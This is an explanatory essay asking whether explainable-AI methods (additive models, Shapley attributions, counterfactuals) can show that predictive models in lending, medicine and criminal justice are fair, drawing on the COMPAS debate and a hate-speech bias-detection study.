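# Can explaining a model's learned relationships show that they are fair?

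## The question and the terms it needs

Lenders, hospitals, employers and courts use predictive models in decisions about people. Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a field of computer science that develops ways to describe how a predictive model produces its outputs. A related field, algorithmic fairness, studies whether such models treat people and groups fairly. Many writers have connected the two fields by claiming that a description of how a model predicts can show that the model is fair.

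Suppose, for example, that a lender's model gives lower scores to people with short credit histories, and the lender publishes that fact. FICO, whose credit scores most American lenders use, publishes similar information. It states on its website that length of credit history makes up 15% of a score, payment history 35%, and amounts owed 30%. A first-time borrower can look up the rule before applying, but whether the rule is fair is still an open question.

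To answer it, one would first want to know whether short credit histories are associated with default and whom the rule affects. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) has evidence on both. Staff matched the credit records of 301,536 anonymous people to demographic data from the Social Security Administration and built their own scoring model, following industry practice. Length of credit history predicted repayment, even when the staff re-estimated the model within single age groups. It also partly stood in for age, in a way that slightly favoured the young. When the re-estimation removed that effect, older people's scores rose and younger people's fell. Recent immigrants repaid better than their scores implied, apparently because their files looked like those of young people, who as a group repay less well.

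The published 15% weight on length of credit history doesn't show how groups differ. Immigrants arrive with no American credit history. Cookson, Guttman-Kenney and Mullins (2025), in *Immigration and Credit in America*, found that immigrants' average score at age thirty is 20 points higher than non-immigrants', but that their average card limits are lower for a decade after arrival. History length also differs by race among people of the same age: Warren, Chege and colleagues (2024), in *Pulse Points*, put the average age of the oldest account at 18 years and 5 months for white consumers and 13 years and 5 months for Black consumers.

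### Models, proxies and explanations

A model here is a rule that uses facts about a person, called inputs, to make a prediction. For a credit model, the inputs might be late payments, balances and the age of the oldest account. The target is the recorded outcome the model is meant to predict, such as a serious delinquency. It usually stands in for something nobody can record directly, such as creditworthiness, which researchers call the construct. Developers train the model with a computer procedure that adjusts its internal numbers until its predictions fit the targets in a set of past cases, the training data. A learned relationship is the way the trained model's prediction depends on one or more inputs. For example, the model may give lower scores to people with shorter credit histories.

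A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which law or morality restricts discrimination. American rules bar race, sex and national origin from credit-scoring models and place some limits on the use of age. A proxy is an input that carries information about a protected attribute. Some authors use the word more narrowly. The Federal Reserve's staff used it only for inputs whose weight in the model was partly due to the attribute, and they found no proxies for race in their model to any substantive degree. Length of credit history is still a proxy for race in the broader sense, because it carries information about a person's likely race, at least in Warren and colleagues' 2022 data.

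An explanation is a description, meant for people, of how a model arrives at its predictions. FICO's percentages are one example, and the ranked list of factors that comes with an individual score is another. Much of the research concerns feature attributions, which give each input a number for its contribution to a prediction. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model does. This condition is easy to overlook because common definitions stress clarity. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Arrieta and colleagues, 2019) defines an explainable system as one that gives a particular audience details or reasons that make its functioning clear or easy to understand, which at most implies that the details or reasons must be accurate.

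### What "fair" can mean

Researchers have written several meanings of fairness as formulas. In the lending case, let Y = 1 mean that the borrower would repay and Ŷ = 1 mean that the decision is to approve. Let S be the score and A the protected attribute, with groups a and b.

Under demographic parity, the lender approves the same share of each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, objected that a lender could meet this condition by approving qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, so long as the percentages matched. It also rules out a perfect predictor whenever the groups repay at different rates. They proposed equalized odds instead, which compares like with like by the actual outcome:

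P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

Among people who would repay, both groups then have the same chance of approval, and the same is true among people who would default. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires this only for people who would repay.

Calibration concerns what a score means. Among applicants with the same score, the same share should repay, whichever group they belong to:

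P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = b)

In the Federal Reserve's data, credit scores are miscalibrated in two directions. Recent immigrants repay better than other people with the same score. Black borrowers, whose average score is lower, repay less well on average than others with the same score. The staff had no data on wealth, employment or education, which might account for the gap. Lenders could make opposite changes and each say they were correcting an unfairness. A lender who wanted equal approval rates would have to relax the approval standards for Black applicants, while one who wanted each score to predict the same repayment rate for every group would have to lower Black applicants' scores further.

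The clash is general. When base rates differ, that is, when the groups differ in the share of members who have the outcome, the group criteria cannot normally all hold at once. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved it for a strict form of calibration together with two conditions that generalise equal error rates: all three hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reached a similar result from one equation about "high-risk" labels:

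FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, PPV is the share of high-risk labels that are correct, FPR is the share of harmless people labeled high-risk, and FNR is the share of true cases that the label misses. If two groups have the same PPV but different p, their FPR and FNR cannot both be equal. The example was COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending. In data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. COMPAS was approximately calibrated, but its false positive rate was 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem applies to any method of computing the scores, so explaining a model, however fully, cannot remove the conflict between fairness criteria, and someone still has to choose one and defend the choice.

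Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, started from individuals: similar people should receive similar treatment. Let M(x) be the probabilities with which person x receives each outcome, D a distance between two such sets of probabilities, and d(x, y) a measure of how much two people differ for the task in hand. The condition, for every pair of people, is

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

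For a yes-or-no loan and the simplest choice of D, two applicants at distance 0.1 may differ in their chance of approval by at most 10 percentage points. Whether the lender's rule is fair then depends on d. Two applicants might have the same income and spotless payment records, but one has three years of credit history and the other has fifteen. The rule may well be unfair to the first if the two count as similar, and may be fine if they don't. A complete account of the lender's model would not supply d. Dwork and colleagues wanted this measure to be public and open to dispute, and they considered obtaining it one of the most challenging parts of their framework.

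### Outcomes and procedures

An auditor can check all the group criteria above with only a record of groups, decisions or scores, and outcomes. Hardt and colleagues call such tests "oblivious" because they ignore which inputs a model uses and how it combines them. For example, checking demographic parity at a bank requires no explanation of the bank's model. These tests measure outcome fairness, which concerns how decisions or errors are distributed among people. Dwork and colleagues' condition also concerns outcomes, but for pairs of individuals.

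Procedural fairness concerns how a decision is made, including which inputs go into it. Explanations look far more relevant here, and Hardt and colleagues themselves give a reason to want them. They showed that two situations can produce identical statistics, so that no oblivious test can tell them apart, and still differ in ways that matter to most people's sense of fairness.

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, combine the two kinds of fairness in a four-way table. They match each person with a financially similar person from the other group, then check whether the model gives both the same prediction and whether it weighs the inputs the same way for both. They focus on cases where the prediction is the same but the reasoning differs. In their example, two applicants with nearly identical finances both get the loan, one because of credit score and income, the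 other mainly because of employment history and collateral. Outcome tests do not detect this difference. Models that satisfied outcome criteria still showed large differences in reasoning on three standard datasets about credit, income and mortgages, and on synthetic data.

A model can also reach fair outcomes because its decision process favours one group. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning*, trained models on one synthetic and six real datasets. Where the data favoured one group, training for demographic parity produced models whose decision process favoured the other, and the two biases cancelled out. Training for procedural fairness removed the bias the model had added and made outcomes more equal, but bias already in the data could still leave them unequal, so a fair process does not guarantee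 fair outcomes either.

Both teams measure procedural fairness by comparing feature attributions between similar people, so any error in the attributions affects the verdict. They also test only one part of what procedural fairness has meant outside computer science. The psychologist Gerald Leventhal listed six components in 1980: consistency, accuracy, ethicality, representativeness, suppression of bias, and correctability. Comparing attributions tests consistency. The credit-history rule would probably pass that test because it applies the same weight to everyone, even though an immigrant with a perfect repayment record abroad would have no way to get it considered.

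### Seven claims about explanation and fairness

Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, reviewed what researchers claim about explanation and fairness. They searched the literature from 2016 to September 2022, narrowed 1,003 records to 122 relevant articles, and followed citations backward and forward to reach 175. They then extracted each claim, labelled it, and grouped the labels until the categories were stable. This produced seven categories of claim, and they raise objections to each.

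| Explanation is supposed to… | An objection from Deck and colleagues |
|---|---|
| help achieve fairness, of no stated kind | Fairness has many conflicting meanings, so counterexamples come easily |
| let people report whether a model meets a formal criterion | A low weight on a protected attribute is neither necessary nor sufficient for parity between groups |
| let people find the sources of formal unfairness | The analysis presupposes a definition of unfairness and often strong causal assumptions |
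| let people reduce formal unfairness | Erasing patterns specific to one group can make predictions worse for that group |
| inform people's judgement of fairness | Whoever supplies the explanation can choose a misleading one |
| improve people's perceptions of fairness | Empty or manipulative explanations can do that too |
| let people build their own, unformalised idea of fairness into a system | Common methods offer few cues that bear on fair outcomes |

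The strong form of the claim in the top row is that explanation is necessary for fairness. *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (Leslie, 2019) takes this position when it describes understanding systems' logic and technical workings as "a precondition for ensuring their safety and fairness". The very strong form is that explanation is sufficient, which is how Arrieta and colleagues treat it when they write that explainability can count as "the capacity to reach and guarantee fairness in ML models".

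Neither sentence is correct as written. Explanation is not necessary for showing fairness, because an auditor who cares only about outcomes can test them from the records. Nor is it sufficient, because a rule can be fully open to inspection and still be unfair. Both texts are more careful elsewhere. Leslie's guide gives developers separate tasks for explaining an outcome and for justifying it, and Arrieta and colleagues later describe explanation as merely "allowing for" an ethical analysis, which is much easier to defend.

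Deck and colleagues found three common faults in these claims. Many are vague about what kind of fairness explanations will bring, and for whom. Many don't state the norm they rely on, so they treat a model's use of race or sex as unfair without giving a reason, although using such attributes can sometimes improve predictions for disadvantaged groups. Some overstate what the methods can do. For example, authors recommend popular feature attributions to people who want to make the distribution of decisions fairer.

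The categories come from interpretive coding, and another team might have chosen different ones. The criticism of vagueness is, if anything, too mild, because Deck and colleagues had already discarded articles too vague to yield any claim. Only 29 of the 175 articles included a study with human subjects, although every claim except the most generic one is about what people will do, judge or feel once they have an explanation.

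Opinions have diverged since 2022. *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024) repeats a softened version of the necessity claim, that it is hard to tell without explainability whether a model operates fairly. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (2025) grants that explanation can in principle help uncover direct discrimination, but argues that it cannot address how the problem is framed, where the data comes from or who is responsible. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) go furthest, arguing in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that explanations produced by probing a trained model from outside are structurally incapable of certifying procedural fairness.

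### The inference

Most of these claims rest on one inference. It goes from a descriptive premise about how the model's predictions depend on its inputs to the normative conclusion that it is fair to treat people according to those predictions. In the lender's case, the premise is that scores fall as credit histories get shorter, and the conclusion is that an applicant with a short history has no fair complaint about a low score. The inference takes several steps, and each can fail while the others hold.

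1. The explanation must be faithful, so that the published weight on credit history is the weight the model really gives it.
2. The relationship it describes must bear on a stated fairness criterion, such as equalized odds or an even procedure.
3. The people who read the explanation must be able to judge correctly from it.
4. The training data must not hide a fault that a faithful explanation would leave out of sight, for example a target that measures creditworthiness worse for immigrants than for others.
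5. The cause of the relationship must be known well enough to tell whether short histories reflect risky borrowing, recent arrival or past exclusion from credit.
6. There must be reasons that make it right to decide by the relationship, over and above the causes that produced it.

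## What explanation methods report about a learned relationship

If a lender's scoring formula is short and public, anyone can see how scores depend on credit history. If the model has thousands of interacting parts, someone has to compute a description of it. This section covers models simple enough to read and two kinds of computed explanation. Shapley attributions divide one prediction among the inputs, and counterfactual explanations describe a change that would have reversed a decision. Each kind of explanation gives different information, and people who confuse them can draw opposite conclusions about fairness from the same model.

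### Models that people can read

A generalized additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

g(E[y]) = b0 + f1(x1) + … + fk(xk)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, which is the probability of the outcome if it is yes-or-no, such as death. The inputs are x1 to xk, b0 is a baseline, and each f is a curve that training fits to the data. The function g puts the probability on a scale where contributions can be any size, usually the log odds, ln[p / (1 − p)]. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

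To predict one patient's risk, you add the height of each curve at that patient's value to the baseline, then convert the total to a probability. For example, a model of death from pneumonia might have a baseline of −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk. If a very high fever adds one point and every other curve is at zero, the total is −1.2 and the risk is 23%.

The method takes training data and produces a model that serves as its own explanation. Each curve shows, for every patient, how the prediction changes over one input's whole range while the other inputs stay fixed. The curves are faithful by construction because they are the calculation the model performs.

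The best-known example of what such a model can reveal comes from a mid-1990s project described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). The project aimed to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. A less accurate system produced readable if-then rules, and one of its rules was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

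The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that these patients died less often than others. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. Without hospital treatment, their risk is much higher than average. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent them home without the treatment that had kept their death rate low.

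The researchers knew several ways to correct what the neural networks had learned about asthma, such as retraining them without asthma patients. But they decided against using the networks because they couldn't see what else the networks had learned. Perhaps pregnant women had also received aggressive care, and the networks had learned to predict lower risk for them. The researchers used logistic regression instead, which had learned the same asthma pattern, but as a visible weight that they could change by hand.

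Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model to one of the project's datasets, which had 14,199 patients and 46 inputs. The model also used ten pairs of inputs, each of which they could plot as a heat map. Asthma still appeared to lower the risk of death, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Nobody had noticed the last two effects in the original study. The team again suspected that early and aggressive care explained them, but had not yet confirmed it.

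Finding the asthma problem took medical knowledge as well as a readable model. In the plots, the cancer term raises risk and the asthma term lowers it. Both fit the data, and nothing marks the asthma term as a mistake. Doctors found it odd because they knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. They could explain it because they knew which patients went to intensive care, although none of the 46 inputs records treatment. They would probably have missed a misleading pattern that matched their expectations.

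Correcting the model takes outside knowledge too. The team could set the asthma term to zero, or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk, but they can't estimate from the data how much it should rise, because few of the asthma patients went without intensive care. Doctors can't ethically withhold that care to find out.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* makes one of the stronger claims about explanation when it suggests that interpretability can guarantee that "an underlying truthful causality exists in the model reasoning". The asthma term is a problem for this claim, because it is about as interpretable as a term can be, and anyone who read it causally would be wrong. Caruana and colleagues warn against such readings. If they added or removed a correlated input and retrained the model, some of the other curves would change shape, even though the patients were the same.

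### Shapley attributions

Many models have no separate curves to plot, so researchers often explain them with feature attributions. Many attribution methods use a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a payoff among the players of a cooperative game. These methods treat the inputs as the players and the prediction as the payoff.

What goes in is a trained model, one person's inputs, and a population to compare that person with. The calculation starts with a value function, v(S), which is the prediction one would expect if one knew only the inputs in the set S. One then adds the person's inputs one at a time and records how much v changes as each one joins. The order matters, so the Shapley value of an input averages its change over every possible order. For input j out of d inputs:

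φj = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

The sum is over every set S of inputs that leaves out j, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before j. The formula gives one number per input, and these numbers add up to this person's prediction minus the average prediction.

The formula doesn't settle what it means to know only some of the inputs, and there are two common answers:

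- The conditional version averages the model's predictions over people who share the known values: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].
- The interventional version keeps the known values and fills in the rest from the whole population, whether or not the combination is realistic: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].

Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two agree only when the inputs are independent of one another. Inputs are rarely independent in data about people.

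Suppose a lender approves everyone with a high income and nobody else. Let I = 1 for applicants with a high income and I = 0 for the rest, so the model is f = I. The applicants fall into two groups of equal size. In group 1, 80% have high incomes, compared with 40% in group 0, so the average prediction is 0.6. Consider a high-income applicant from group 0, whom the lender approves.

| What one knows about the applicant | Conditional v | Interventional v |
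|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Group only | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Income only | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With two inputs there are two orders, so each attribution is the average of two differences.

Conditional version:

- group: ½ [(0.4 − 0.6) + (1 − 1)] = −0.1
- income: ½ [(1 − 0.6) + (1 − 0.4)] = 0.5

Interventional version:

- group: ½ [(0.6 − 0.6) + (1 − 1)] = 0
- income: ½ [(1 − 0.6) + (1 − 0.6)] = 0.4

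Both sets add up to 0.4, the gap between this applicant's prediction of 1 and the average of 0.6. They differ on whether group membership counted against the applicant, and both are right because they measure different things. The interventional version measures how the formula's output changes when someone changes one entry and leaves the others alone. Changing the group entry does nothing, so group gets zero. The conditional version measures how learning a fact changes what one should expect the model to predict. Someone who learns only that the applicant belongs to group 0 should lower the expected prediction from 0.6 to 0.4, so group gets a negative number.

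Researchers have argued about which version to use. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) calls the conditional version a misconception. It also notes that the theory behind SHAP, a widely used software package for Shapley attributions, relies on the conditional version, while parts of the code compute the interventional one. A user who reads the theory and runs the code may therefore misdescribe the result. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) defends both versions, arguing that the choice depends on whether one wants to describe a particular model or the correlations in the data.

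The second view seems right, and fairness illustrates why. If an applicant asks whether the lender's formula uses group membership, the interventional number answers the question: it is zero, because the formula doesn't. An investigator who suspects that an input stands in for race has reason to look at the conditional number. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) gives the example of redlining, in which lenders refused to serve certain neighbourhoods and so excluded Black residents without mentioning race. The conditional method may help to expose such a proxy because it can give credit to an input the model never uses.

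The conditional version requires an estimate of how all the inputs vary together, which is hard to get when there are many inputs. The interventional version runs the model on combinations of inputs that don't occur, such as a 22-year-old with 25 years of credit history, where the model has had no data to learn from.

Neither number measures a disparity between groups. In the lending example, the groups' approval rates differ by 0.4, but their conditional attributions for group differ by only 0.2 (−0.1 for everyone in group 0 and +0.1 for everyone in group 1). The Shapley formula attributes the other half of the gap to income because it splits the credit between the two inputs.

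The conditional version can also make identical treatment look unequal. A high-income applicant from group 1 gets 0.3 for income and 0.1 for group, while one from group 0 gets 0.5 and −0.1. The lender looked only at their incomes, which were the same. Anyone who tests procedural fairness by comparing the attributions of similar people would find a difference in reasoning that isn't in the formula. Popoola and Sheppard's survey uses the conditional version to define Shapley values, so it matters which version an audit computes.

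The word "interventional" is also misleading, because the method changes an entry in the model's input without accounting for what that change would do in the world. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a version that accounts for those effects. In the lending example, if belonging to group 0 causes lower incomes, for instance through discrimination at work, group gets −0.1 again. If group and income are correlated for some other reason and neither affects the other, group gets zero. The model and the data are the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from the assumption about causes.

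The attribution also depends on the comparison population. In the interventional version, the approved applicant's income gets 0.4 when compared with all applicants and 0.6 when compared with group 0 alone, where the average prediction is 0.4. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and they want researchers to report the ones they made. The number of choices involved helps explain why, in practice, different methods often rank the same inputs differently.

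### Counterfactual explanations

An applicant whom a lender has turned down may care less about credit for the prediction than about what would have changed it. A counterfactual explanation describes a smallest change to the inputs that would reverse the decision, for example: "with 3,000 more income you would have been approved". As a formula, one looks for the x′ that solves

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

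where x is the application as it stands and d measures how far apart two applications are. What goes in is the model, one person's inputs and this distance measure. What comes out is another, imaginary application that the lender would have approved.

Suppose the lender adds the applicant's income in thousands to twice the number of years of credit history, and approves totals of 60 or more. An applicant with an income of 51,000 and three years of history has a total of 57. The lender would have approved the loan if the applicant had 3,000 more income or a year and a half more credit history. Which change is smaller depends on how d compares a thousand in income with a year of history, and the model does not determine that comparison. The lender could choose d so that the explanations always mention income and never credit history, and every explanation would still be true.

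Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, raises two further problems with counterfactuals. The smallest change that would alter the decision may differ from person to person. A counterfactual also doesn't help a decision-maker who knows something relevant that isn't in the database, because it doesn't show how to weigh that fact against the rest of the score.

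A counterfactual explanation gives one point on the other side of the boundary between approval and refusal. It doesn't describe the rest of the boundary or show whether another group faces a stricter one. An auditor could search for cases where changing only the protected attribute reverses the decision, and finding one would prove that the model uses the attribute. The search would find no such cases for the lender who looks only at income. Counterfactual fairness is a different idea. It requires the prediction to stay the same when a person's protected attribute changes along with everything that the attribute causes.

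### The case for using only readable models

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks much of this effort is misplaced. She argues that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining complicated ones.

Some explanations take the form of a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Cynthia Rudin argues that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original perfectly, the original would be unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the reader can't tell which cases those are. Even a near-perfect imitation may use different inputs. If a model predicts arrest from age and criminal history, and both correlate with race, a second model could predict nearly the same thing from race. The explanation "This person is predicted to be arrested because they are black"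 would then match the outputs but misdescribe the calculation.

This objection is strong against imitation models but weaker against the other methods here. In the lending example, the interventional value of zero for group membership is an exact answer to a narrow question. Rudin's complaint that explanations often leave out too much to be useful applies more widely.

Her other main argument is that readable models are usually as accurate as less readable ones when the data consist of meaningful, structured facts such as age or number of arrests. The pneumonia results support her. Caruana and colleagues scored each method by how often it ranked a patient who died above one who survived. Their additive model with pairs scored 0.858, against 0.846 for random forests and 0.849 for boosted trees, both of which are much harder to read. On a second task, predicting which patients would return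 to hospital within 30 days, it tied with boosted trees at 0.783. But that model had more than 4,000 terms, and the paper shows only the top six for each of three patients. Readability is a matter of degree, because nobody will check that many terms for another problem like the asthma rule.

For predicting crime, Rudin's example is much smaller. A program called CORELS searched the data from Broward County, Florida, for the best short list of rules, and found this one:

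- If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Its error rates on the same data are similar to those of COMPAS, the proprietary score whose unequal error rates set off much of the debate about algorithmic fairness.

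### What COMPAS depends on

ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, made the public accusation against COMPAS in 2016. Its reporters compared error rates and used a regression to estimate how COMPAS scores depended on race. According to ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe*, Black defendants were 45 percent more likely to get a higher score after adjustment for later reoffending, criminal history, age and gender. Northpointe, now called equivant, owns COMPAS.

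Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, tried to work out what the secret formula does. The company's guide for practitioners gives the score for violent reoffending as a weighted sum of age, age at first arrest and several subscales, such as history of violence. Only the two age terms can lower the score. So at any given age, the lowest scores should belong to people with no criminal past who have just been arrested for the first time. If the formula is linear, a plot of scores against age should have a straight lower edge.

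The relationship with age is curved. For the general score, the team estimated that the edge falls by 0.056 points a year up to age 33, by 0.033 a year until about 50, and by 0.021 a year after that. Youth therefore counts for more than a straight line would suggest.

In ProPublica's data, Black defendants had a median age of 27, against 33 for white defendants. ProPublica sorted people into three broad age bands. Within a band, younger people get higher scores and are more often Black, so a regression can attribute to race an effect of age. Rudin and colleagues subtracted their estimated age curve from the scores and tried to predict the remainder with and without race as an input. Adding race reduced the typical error by only 2% to 3%. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

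"Weak" is accurate, since race slightly improved the predictions in all eight comparisons the researchers ran. Their reconstruction also left much of the score unexplained. They had none of the answers to the questions about work, education and drug use, including one about how hard the defendant finds it to get a job above the minimum wage. Only the company can check their conclusion. But they showed that ProPublica's regression can't establish that COMPAS uses race, and that a secret formula makes this kind of mistake easy.

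They then considered a fully transparent rule that predicts an arrest only if the defendant is 24 or younger. Its false positive rate is about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white ones, and its false negative rate is about 10 points higher for white defendants. By ProPublica's test of equal error rates, this rule is unfair too. Its gaps are smaller than those for COMPAS, but a simple model that also uses the number of prior offenses matches COMPAS's gaps.

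Rudin and colleagues also dismiss the comparison of error rates. They reason that because ProPublica adjusted for age and criminal history in its regression, it must have thought a score that depended only on those two things would be fair. This doesn't follow, because someone can object both to a formula that uses race and to a formula that wrongly labels harmless Black defendants as dangerous more often than harmless white defendants. Evidence that a formula doesn't use race doesn't answer the second objection.

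Rudin and colleagues make a more modest but stronger case for transparency itself. An open rule is easier to debate, and it lets people contest mistakes. Glenn Rodríguez was denied parole after an error on his COMPAS form, and he couldn't get it corrected because he couldn't show that it had changed his score. Rudin and colleagues count the ability to contest mistakes as a kind of procedural fairness, and it corresponds closely to what Leventhal called correctability.

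### The replies

The journal published six commentaries, and Rudin and her co-authors answered them in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020).

Northpointe's representatives wrote that the guide described the score informally and that transformations of variables were beyond its scope. This nearly concedes that age enters the score nonlinearly. Rudin and colleagues replied that the guide prints an equation. The company's stronger objection was that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas the reconstruction had counted charges. When Rudin's team reran part of the analysis with arrests, they found a somewhat clearer link to criminal history, so their earlier suggestion that COMPAS hardly depends on criminal history may partly reflect the data they used.

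Another dispute was about how many items affect the score. Rudin had argued that if clerks make mistakes in 1% of entries, a form with 130 items will usually contain at least one (the probability is 73%). But equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, which answered an earlier critique, states that most of the 137 items assess a person's needs and aren't used to predict risk. Rudin and colleagues accept that the violent score uses at most 26 of them. At the same error rate, the chance of at least one mistake in 26 items is 23%, which is still high for a score that can keep someone in prison.

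Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke, supported the authors' case against secret algorithms. He pointed out that Wisconsin's Supreme Court had allowed COMPAS because judges may discount its score, but that a judge who can't see the formula understands the score no better than the defense does.

Alexandra Chouldechova raised the most important objection in *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*. She agreed that transparency matters but argued that a simple public formula isn't enough, because risk is only one part of a decision about bail or parole and nobody has written down the other parts. She also argued that when the data misrepresent a group, the bias may be no easier to find in a simple model than in a complicated one.

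Rudin and colleagues answered that bias is often much easier to detect in a readable model, and asked whether ProPublica would have written its article if everyone had known that COMPAS was a simple function of age and criminal history. Perhaps it wouldn't have, but that concerns what reporters find suspicious and doesn't answer Chouldechova's point. A rule that counts prior arrests looks the same on paper whether, for the same conduct, the police arrest two groups equally often or arrest one twice as often as the other.

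Simplicity and fairness do not necessarily conflict. Many different models often predict about equally well on the same data, so a developer can look among them for one that is both simple and fairer. Such a model may not exist for a given problem, but a developer who starts by approximating a complicated model is unlikely to find it if it does.

### Why the relationship holds and whether to use it

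Rudin notes that in this field "explanation" means an account of how a model works, not how the world works. The asthma rule shows how much the two can differ. In the additive model, asthma lowers the predicted risk of death. An interventional Shapley attribution for a patient with asthma would give asthma a negative value. A patient just below the threshold for admission might get the counterfactual explanation "without asthma, you would have been admitted". All three explanations would be faithful to the model, but none would include intensive care, because the model has no input for it.

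Even someone who knows the cause of a relationship still has to decide which uses it suits. A hospital can use the asthma rule to forecast how many of its pneumonia patients will die next winter under its present practices, because its doctors will keep sending asthma patients to intensive care. But if the hospital uses the same rule, with an identical curve, to choose whom to admit, some asthma patients may die.

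A judge can read the whole age rule from Broward County in a few seconds and know exactly how it treats a 23-year-old defendant. The judge still has to decide whether it is fair to keep that person in jail before trial because others of the same age are often arrested again.

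## How reliably explanations detect unfair predictions

To test whether explanations can reveal unfair predictions, researchers need a separate way to measure the unfairness. In hate speech detection, if a model rates a comment about Muslims as toxic, they can replace "Muslims" with "Christians", run the model again and see how much the rating changes. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, used such substitutions to test 16 variants of feature attribution. Their results are the best evidence so far that explanations can help detect unfair predictions.

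### A test on hate speech

The team took comments from two public datasets, Civil Comments and Jigsaw, that mention a race (Black or white), a gender (female or male) or a religion (Christian, Muslim or Jewish). They left out comments with slurs, because a slur is a good reason to call a comment toxic. They tested five language models. BERT and RoBERTa are encoder models, which turn text into numbers for a classifier, and the team trained them to label comments. Llama3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B are small models that generate text, and the team asked them whether each comment was toxic. The team excluded models that write out their reasoning first, because their answers depended mostly on that reasoning rather than on the comment.

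They measured the individual unfairness of a prediction as

IU(x) = | f(x) − average of f(x′) |

Here f is the probability of the label the model chose for comment x, and each x′ is the same comment with the identity words swapped for those of another group. If the probability of "toxic" is 80% for a comment about Black people and 70% for the same comment about white people, the unfairness is 10 percentage points. This measure is close to Dwork and colleagues' condition, with the distance set to zero between comments that differ only in the group they mention.

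Each explanation method gives every word in the comment a number. As the measure of reliance on identity, the team took the largest such number, ignoring its sign, among the identity words. They then computed the correlation between reliance and unfairness across comments, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. These are some of the results for race on Civil Comments:

| Method | What it measures for a word | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
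|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, ignoring direction | How far the prediction moves when one removes the word | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Attention | The weight on the word when the model combines words | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Gradient, overall size | How sensitive the prediction is to small changes in the numbers that represent the word | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Integrated Gradients, averaged | Gradients added up along a path from a neutral input to the real one | 0.45 | 0.04 |
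| KernelSHAP | An estimate of the word's Shapley value | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Gradient, averaged | The same sensitivities, with positive and negative ones cancelling out | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Explanations can find biased predictions, but how reliably they do so depends heavily on the method and the model. On Qwen3-4B, even the best correlation is modest, though it can still be useful. When 4,000 of that model's predictions were ranked by the overall size of the gradient and the top half were flagged, swapping the race changed the flagged predictions by 5.02 percentage points on average and the others by 0.09. An auditor who checked only the flagged half would have found 98% of the total change. Part of this may reflect how certain the model was, since neither a small change to the input nor a swapped word moves a probability much when it is already close to 0 or 100%.

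Occlusion's success is less surprising given how closely it resembles the unfairness measure. Both change an identity word and rerun the model, but occlusion removes the word while the unfairness measure replaces it. An auditor who can swap the words can measure the unfairness directly and doesn't need the explanation. Explanations are more useful when good swapped versions are hard to write, or when nobody has a full list of the words that matter. The team tested the second case for gender by computing reliance from a handful of pronouns but measuring unfairness with 222 words for each gender. Detection worked almost as well.

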